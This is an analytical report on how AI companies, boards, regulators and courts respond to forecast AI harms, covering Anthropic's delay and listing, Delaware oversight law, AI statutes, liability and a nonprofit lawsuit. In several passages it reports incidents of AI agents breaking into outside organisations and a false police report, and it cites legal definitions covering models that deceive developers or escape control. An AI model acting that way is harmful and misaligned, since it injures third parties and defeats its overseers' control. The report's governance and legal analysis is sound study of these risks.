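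A completely invented delay is much less likely. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Hundreds of employees would probably also know if no run had been planned for November, and some could tell a journalist. The transfer of staff is harder to fake than a date and probably more expensive. Outsiders cannot tell how much the safety work will delay the model.

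Anthropic kept selling improved versions of its existing models while it held back its newest ones, and it lost little revenue from existing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its listing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of some new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

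A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investment article, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, having it six weeks late would cost

6 × $1.3 billion × 0.1 ≈ $0.8 billion.

The 10% is invented, and the loss would be greater if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Even so, the delay was probably a real expense that the company could easily afford, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

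The listing may explain how Anthropic described the delay. Before selling shares worth $81 billion on 19 November, Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk, telling investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue growth. Leaving this out could have led to lawsuits. Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic presented the delay as an act of leadership. The listing does not explain the delay itself very well, because a company that wanted only to sell shares would have had little reason to create such a risk.

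The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence that investors liked the delay. They could already have read about a delay in the prospectus, so the share price may already have reflected much of its cost. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives three other reasons for the rise: reports of an announcement about encryption, speculation about strong November revenue, and the addition of the shares to global indexes at the end of that day, which required some funds to buy them.

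Expected regulation is a more convincing additional motive. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to change and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. In the essay that revealed the delay, Amodei also proposed a law that would slow every frontier company. A company that has already slowed down can argue for such a law without seeming hypocritical, and it loses less if the law passes. Smaller rivals might find the requirements harder to afford.

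According to Tech Trenches, however, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill in October that would have let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's November proposal went much further. Either the company had changed its mind within six weeks or it was asking for more in public than it expected to get. In both cases, the delay made the public request more credible, which gave Anthropic an immediate reason to announce the delay, though not necessarily to make it.

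Thezvi had interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators, and that its core business plan was to have AI build better AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company told investors new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them in time. A six-week delay departs from the position on slowing down alone, but it doesn't change the plan to have AI build better AI.

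### Evidence and the size of the response

Companies generally took stronger action when the evidence was more direct. When tests were inconclusive, they usually added safeguards and went ahead. When results were clear, they restricted or withheld a finished model, and after incidents they stopped some training. Astra was an exception because OpenAI had already promised to halt. The first Claude and Anthropic's latest delay were also exceptions, because Anthropic made a substantial sacrifice each time without waiting for the model to cause harm.

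The pattern may partly reflect which decisions become public. A company has good reason to announce a precaution and to keep quiet about a warning it rejected. The public learned of Anthropic's decisions in 2022 and February 2025 from journalists. There may be other, unreported cases, including some where staff raised the same kind of concern and the company released the model on schedule. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often a forecast leads to a delay.

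The companies' stated motives are also hard to test, because nearly every time they acted on a forecast, they also had an immediate reason to act. OpenAI's framework obliged it to respond to Astra's capabilities. Anthropic had its own weights to protect, and both companies had worried employees. The forecasts still mattered, since someone had to believe Astra might be dangerous before the framework could apply. But there is little evidence that an AI company will accept a large loss because of a forecast alone. The strongest possible example is the first Claude, but Anthropic did not know then how much it would lose by holding it back.

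Observed incidents alone did not always lead companies to hold back models. Four companies reported that their models had broken into outside systems, and one of them, Google, announced its next flagship model less than two weeks after its disclosure. Companies seem to pause when they blame the model and its training for an incident, and to fix the test when they blame the settings.

Anthropic's actions in January will be a better test of its intentions than its announcement was. If the company publishes the security and alignment standard it set in the autumn, and an evaluator with access to its records confirms that it met the standard before pretraining began, the delay will look like a real response to forecast risk. If pretraining begins on the planned date and Anthropic publishes no standard, outsiders won't be able to distinguish the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs.

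## What boards of AI companies must and can do about forecast harm

Executives announced the decisions to delay or withhold models, but the board of directors has final authority in an American company. The board can stop a training run or replace the chief executive. The law of the state where the company is incorporated determines what the board must do about a danger. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all incorporated in Delaware. xAI belongs to SpaceX, a Texas company, so Delaware's rules don't apply to its directors.

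### When shareholders can sue directors over a risk

Delaware judges apply the *business judgement rule*, which presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake in the decision. Unless shareholders can rebut that presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule protects a board that hears a safety team's warning, discusses it and releases the model anyway, as well as one that holds the model back and loses money. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders seeking damages from them usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

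The *duty of oversight* applies to directors who made no decision because they did not know, or did not want to know, what was going on. William Allen, a Delaware judge, set it out in the 1996 Caremark case. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to have a system that keeps it informed.

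LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* gives the modern test. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reasonable reporting system for the company's most important legal risks, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its red flags. Mondaq (2021) quotes a judge who called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff to win on.

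The Citigroup case of 2009 arose after the bank lost billions of dollars on securities tied to risky American mortgages. Shareholders argued that its directors had ignored public warnings, including an economist's 2005 column about a housing bubble and the later collapse of mortgage lenders. The judge, William Chandler, dismissed the claims that directors had failed in their duty of oversight, because that duty does not make them liable for "failure to predict the future". Citigroup had a committee that oversaw risk, and a bank makes its money by taking risks. Chandler also worried that hindsight would distort a judge's view of the warnings.

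Shareholders did better in court when directors had no way of hearing a warning. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products had killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder said that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that the board's minutes mentioned none of them. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) adds that the board had no committee on food safety. The directors answered that government inspectors visited the factories. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that complying with regulations does not show that the board had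 its own system for monitoring food safety.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) involved both kinds of failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the board allegedly had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and allegedly ignored red flags between the crashes, the most obvious of which was the first crash itself. The directors first held a call about that crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The court let both claims proceed, but the directors settled before trial, so it did not find them liable.

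A disputed forecast that a model will soon help people make biological weapons resembles the warnings at Citigroup. Directors who hear it, consider it and disagree are probably safe from this kind of suit even if the forecast proves right. A report that the company's own agents have broken into another organisation puts directors much closer to the position of Boeing's board between the crashes. The directors of the companies whose models did this in 2026 now have a red flag on record, which makes it riskier for them to do nothing. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a frontier AI company's safety oversight, so these conclusions are inferred from cases in other industries. AI also has fewer detailed safety laws than food and aviation, and judges are readier to blame directors for ignoring breaches of the law than for misjudging a business risk.

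The threat of a lawsuit gives directors only a modest reason to act on a forecast. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, observe that these cases have followed a "corporate trauma". Shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so they have little to claim before the harm occurs, and the public's losses count only if they also cost the company money. Even after Boeing's two crashes, the directors' personal risk proved small. Insurers paid the settlement, which JD Supra puts at $237.5 million, about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crashes cost the company.

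The cases give directors a strong reason to ask for safety reports and to record what they did about them. Delaware shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can demand certain company records before they sue. In the Boeing case, the court was willing to infer that if evidence helpful to the directors was missing from those records, it did not exist (Weil, 2021). In 2025, Delaware limited this right mostly to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers given to directors, which makes the minutes even more important. A director is usually safer with a written record, even though an engineer's lawyer may advise against putting a hazard in writing.

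### What a public benefit corporation may weigh

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance profit with a public purpose. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", and the company's stated public benefit. That benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

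An ordinary Delaware board also has room for caution. It is supposed to serve shareholders in the end, but it can nearly always argue that avoiding a disaster protects the company's long-term value. Public benefit corporation status matters when a precaution would cost shareholders money even in the long run, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Under the act-now-or-wait rule, an ordinary board that is open about its reasons has to use the company's share of the loss, sL, while the directors of a public benefit corporation may count the whole loss, L.

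But nobody can make them do so. Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, not the people the company's conduct affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company also warns them it may not achieve that purpose.

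OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, did not oppose the change once OpenAI had accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is much stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, but the directors must still judge whether a forecast is credible and what the mission requires.

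### Who could act on a forecast

Three arrangements give people other than the executives a role in judging a forecast.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board committee in the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The existing trustees choose new ones | Each company's own board |
| What does it see? | Safety tests of major models; its chair may attend the company's board meetings | Risk Reports that need its approval; its other information is mostly not public | Reports from safety teams, auditors and evaluators |
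| What can it stop? | The release of a model | Plans that depend on a Risk Report it must approve | The accord names nothing specific |
| Known use | No known halt | It has elected directors; no known refusal of a report | None |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power. Under the 2025 conditions, it can require safeguards and halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. When the conditions took effect, every other member of the foundation's board, which was meant to supervise the company, also sat on the company's board. The conditions required that, within a year, at least one more foundation director not sit on the company's board.

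Kolter declined in November 2025 to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee exists to make decisions like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but its role in that one is unclear. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that researchers raised the concerns and the head of safety systems explained the decision, but does not mention the committee. It may have approved the decision, prompted it or learned of it afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face came from models still under test, so halting a release would not have prevented it. The committee would have needed to use its more general power to require safeguards.

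Anthropic's trust exercises its power mainly by electing directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its single special share lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust does not set strategy and cannot dismiss the chief executive, though the directors it elects could. It can also veto some Risk Reports under Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company can rewrite.

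The trustees have appointed members of Anthropic's board, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They have experience of regulated industry and government but are not AI specialists, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators to explain technical forecasts. Thezvi similarly complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

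The trust also lost some control as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the company's filing. The first gave the founders no special share, but a later draft added one that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven founders has a vote on how to use that share. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it can restrain the founders only while they or the employees accept this.

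Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The committee is to oversee safety controls, receive reports on them and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not establish a common testing method or a common auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

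The committee could have more legal effect in Delaware than the accord itself. A board that sets up such a committee is much less likely to lose a case like Marchand, because it has a reporting system. But each serious report the committee receives is a possible red flag, so its members will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. So a weak voluntary promise can give directors a personal reason to act, provided the reports are frank.

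### Google, Meta and xAI

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations with controlling founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Neither company has an outside body like Anthropic's trust, so directors who wanted to stop a model against the founders' wishes would be opposing the people who can replace them. Shareholder suits have had some effect at Alphabet, which settled one about antitrust compliance in 2025 by promising to spend $500 million over ten years and to create a board committee on risk and compliance.

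Founder control can also protect a company from investors who want it to be more careful. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024. Elon Musk now controls it through SpaceX. Texas lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a set stake, which can be as high as 3%. At SpaceX's value when it listed in June 2026, about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $53 billion.

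### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The non-profit controlled the company, and the directors had no duty to maximise investors' profits. They had about as much formal independence as any AI company's board has had, but Altman was back in his job within five days.

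The board's decision was legally valid, but it had almost no support from the people on whom OpenAI depended. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* describes how customers began looking for other suppliers. Most of the directors resigned. If they had kept to their decision, they might have been left in control of a company with few staff.

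The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI did not publish the full review, but the summary it released in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, later said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute over his honesty, but the directors were not acting on a forecast of harm, and the record does not support the popular story that they acted to prevent a dangerous AI breakthrough.

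A board that acted on a forecast might have an even harder time than the 2023 directors, who gave staff little explanation. It would have to persuade people of a harm that none of them had seen. But delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and by 2026 many employees of AI companies wanted their employers to slow down, so a staff walkout might help the board.

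Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, told TheWrap that the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three and replace Amodei, but they would then need the cooperation of his fellow founders and thousands of employees with shares in the company. They would have a better chance if they could publish an evaluator's findings and had already agreed with staff and computing suppliers on what result would justify a halt.

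### What Anthropic's listing changes

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, public investors gained little say over how it treats risks. The founders have more votes on general matters than all public investors combined, and the trust chooses most of the board. The founders' advantage has no fixed end date, but according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, it begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row.

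Financial pressure can still influence the board. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The amount due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, though its cash and short-term investments would cover it nearly twice. A pause of several years would still be hard to afford, because the company would have to pay for computers it was not using to train new models, and it might need to raise money from investors just after its growth had slowed. But Anthropic made most of these commitments before it listed, and a private company with the same bills would also need investors.

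The share price also affects employees. They could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders have to wait as long as 180 days to sell the rest. A delay that lowers the price during those months costs staff money, and they can see the loss every day. OpenAI has so far avoided this pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), it had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting.

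A company's share price gives it no reason to prevent human extinction. Thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors gain nothing by demanding a discount for that risk, since none of them would be alive to benefit from a better investment. They have reason to care about accidents that ruin Anthropic but leave them alive, such as a theft of its models or an attack by its agents that leads governments to shut it down. Anthropic warned investors of catastrophe in its prospectus, and they still paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 it first proposed.

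Disclosure rules give directors a more personal reason to take forecasts seriously. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a new listing can recover losses caused by misleading statements in the registration documents, and directors can be personally liable unless they investigated reasonably. The law's usual protection for companies' forecasts does not cover an initial public offering, which helps to explain the length of Anthropic's list of risks. Such a list protects a company from lawsuits whether or not the company acts on the risks. Thezvi, who read Anthropic's filing closely, thought it still played down the danger and treated aligning AI as a routine problem.

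Securities law also treats a forecast differently once the harm has begun. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because the company had described a security failure as a possibility when it had already found one. For the same reason, Anthropic could not safely have described attacks by its models as only a possibility after they had broken into three organisations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing cites the recent incidents. As a listed company, Anthropic must also report a cybersecurity incident on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. This rule would probably cover a serious theft of model weights, but it might not cover an attack by Anthropic's agents on someone else.

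The listing makes it easier for shareholders to challenge in court how Anthropic's board balances profit and public benefit. Before the listing, shareholders needed to hold 2% of the company's shares between them to sue, a stake worth about $22 billion at the listing price. Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed company sue if they hold shares worth $2 million, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at that price. Investors could argue that Anthropic is too cautious or that it is too reckless, and the same lenient legal test would apply to both claims.

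Many more people can now ask to see the board's minutes. A shareholder who asks must have a proper purpose and, if that purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, some evidence of it. The company can usually insist on confidentiality, so the public may learn what the minutes contain only if a lawsuit quotes them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI routinely publishes minutes or votes from its board or safety committee. The trust does not publish its own, and the White House accord does not require its committees to publish theirs. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders have no reliable way to find out whether its directors have discussed what would convince them of this.

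## Legal duties, liability and insurance

Directors seldom pay for a disaster personally, but their company can. Legislators can set penalties for failing to prepare, courts can award damages after harm occurs, and insurers can charge annual premiums to cover harm that may never happen. Each of these costs gives the company a reason to act now only if the cost is large enough and management expects it soon enough.

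### What the new AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to forecast. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could harm the public on a large scale. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to justify it and explain how uncertain it is.

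This duty applies before any test has shown a danger. Other duties in the Code depend on test results or incidents. A model that reaches a tier needs matching safeguards. A company has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days to report a death.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act binds every provider. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models a company is still testing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

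California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A risk can meet this definition before any harm has occurred.

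Most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues had called such thresholds imperfect but necessary. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most of the incidents on the law's list involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law may not have required a report.

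SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a conditional commitment in that framework becomes a legal duty, at least until the company rewrites it. The company can do so if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, which probably limits how far the law can enforce its better-known Preparedness Framework.

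New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed that ban, the part of the bill under which a forecast could have blocked a release. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits, which are routine and do not depend on a forecast, a bad test result or an incident.

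| | Duties that begin with a forecast or a schedule | Duties that begin with a test result | Duties that begin with an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Estimate when models will pass the next tier | Apply the safeguards for the tier | Report within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish a framework and assess risks | Follow the framework's own thresholds | Report within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
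| New York | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European penalty is much larger for a big company. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A 3% fine would be $138 million on 2025 revenue and more than $1 billion on revenue for all of 2026. By contrast, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

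A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of complying with a duty to the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If it could save $20 million by skipping a safeguard its framework promised, a single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. The American laws therefore do more to produce evidence than to make harm expensive. Published frameworks and incident records can later help someone who sues.

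### Why paying afterwards may come too late

Most lawsuits over accidents are for *negligence*. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is the weather forecasters' rule, C < pL, where L includes everyone's loss, not only the defendant's. If courts applied the rule perfectly and companies could always pay the damages, a company would have the same reason to take precautions as society does.

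The harm must also be *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable person could have expected harm of that general kind. AI companies will find it hard to deny that the dangers they publish warnings about were foreseeable. Their safety frameworks list biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so if a company forecasts one of these harms and doesn't act, the forecast can later become evidence against it.

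Plaintiffs must prove more than foreseeability to win a case. A court may blame the criminal who misused a model more than the company that made it. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss suits by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The plaintiff in a negligence case also usually has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably obey its developer, a company that followed the best available practice may escape liability for a disaster it had predicted.

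Strict liability would remove this last difficulty. It makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if the company was careful. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting with explosives. From 9 December 2026, European countries are due to apply a version of it to software, including AI, under new product liability rules that cover injury and property damage from defective programs.

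Under either rule, a company can't pay more than it has, which Shavell calls the "judgment-proof" problem. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone could cover the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses as a threshold for catastrophe more than a hundred times over. But American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million or more, so a pandemic that killed a million people would cost roughly $10 trillion or more. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most about a tenth of that. Liability can therefore give a company a strong reason to prevent a costly cyberattack but little reason to prevent the disasters that worry people most.

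### Weil's proposal for smaller cases

Courts cannot collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible or destroys the legal system. But the company may first cause a smaller accident that it can pay for, and that accident may show that it took a much larger risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts add punitive damages in the smaller case to charge the company for the uninsurable risk it took.

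The example from the opening section shows how this could change a decision. In that example, a precaution costs $10 million and prevents 80% of a $1,000 million loss that has a 5% chance of happening. A company that would bear 10% of the loss saves only $4 million on average by taking the precaution, and it would need to bear 25% to break even.

Suppose that the same fault also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident with $5 million of damage, and that the precaution cuts this to 4%. Avoiding ordinary damages is worth 16% of $5 million, or $0.8 million, so the company's total saving rises to $4.8 million. That is still too little. If D is the punitive award, in millions, the company breaks even when

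4 + 0.8 + 0.16D = 10,

which gives D = 32.5. The company would then have as much reason to take the precaution as if it bore 25% of the disaster.

Charging for the whole uninsured risk would require a larger award. The company would not have to pay $900 million of the possible loss, which has an expected value of $45 million. Because the smaller accident happens only one time in five, the award would have to be five times that, or $225 million. A company with assets of $100 million could not pay this, but it could pay the $32.5 million that is enough to change its decision. The main attraction of the idea is that a court can make the precaution worthwhile before any disaster by awarding much less than the disaster would cost.

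American law on punitive damages is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally award them for malice or recklessness, and a company might have run the risk without either. Weil thinks that courts could extend the doctrine but that legislators may have to change it. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards should seldom be ten or more times the ordinary damages. The break-even award above is 6.5 times the ordinary damages, but the full award is 45 times. In 1993 the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions, which supports the proposal. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. This weakens the proposal more, since that group would include nearly everyone at risk from an AI disaster. A state could avoid part of this problem by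 charging for the risk through a fine or tax.

Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such estimates would apply. A court that overestimated the danger would discourage useful products. A rough estimate may be good enough, because any award above $32.5 million makes the company in the example act. But that threshold is calculated from the 5% figure, and if the true figure were 0.5%, the precaution would not be worth its cost to anyone.

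Another difficulty is that the smaller accident may never happen. If a model behaved well until it could do irreparable damage, no one would have a case to bring before then. The incidents of 2026 make this less worrying for agents that exceed their authority, though not for a biological attack. Large awards would also give companies more reason to hide small accidents. Punitive damages therefore need to be combined with incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the reporting rules should cover accidents that injure nobody.

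Companies will probably ask for protection from lawsuits if they follow the rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks compliance should not shield companies from liability and that regulation and product liability should work together.

### Asking a court to stop harm that has not happened

A court can also order a company to stop something dangerous before it causes damage. US federal courts, though, hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*. Under the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the plaintiff's injury must be concrete, personal to them, and "actual or imminent". The defendant's conduct must be the cause, and the court must be able to remedy the injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept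 their calls, because a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on several guesses. The Supreme Court's decisions also allow a suit over a "substantial risk" of harm, but they don't set a fixed percentage for what counts as substantial.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in a California court. They asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

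Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both observed incidents and forecasts. The incidents include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The forecasts come largely from the defendants and include Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". The non-profits also cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

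These plaintiffs would probably fail the federal test. The incidents mostly injured other people, and the risk of extinction is not personal to the plaintiffs because the whole population shares it. Amodei's 25% estimate has no date and covers many ways for things to go badly, so it is poor evidence that a particular injury is imminent. Halting five American developers would not stop developers elsewhere, so the defendants could also argue that the remedy would not work.

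The non-profits avoided much of this by suing in a state court, where the federal limits on standing do not apply. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for federal cases a year later. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the non-profits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the companies' models. This claim seems intended to satisfy the state test.

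If the court hears the case, the plaintiffs will still have to show that the order is justified. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they allege are unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The evidence for hacking is much stronger than for the rest because hacking has already happened. A judge could ban unauthorised access and require better containment without accepting any forecast of extinction. To freeze all development, the judge would have to decide that the future harm is likely enough and that no narrower order would be sufficient. The companies will probably answer that California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate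 frontier models rather than ban them.

Bot Mutiny reported that the suit had produced no ruling and no response from the defendants by 13 November, and no ruling appears to have come by early December. A press release reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* describes the plaintiffs as asking the court to intervene "before disaster strikes". Their chances probably depend more on the incidents than on this forecast, although they have presented the forecast clearly.

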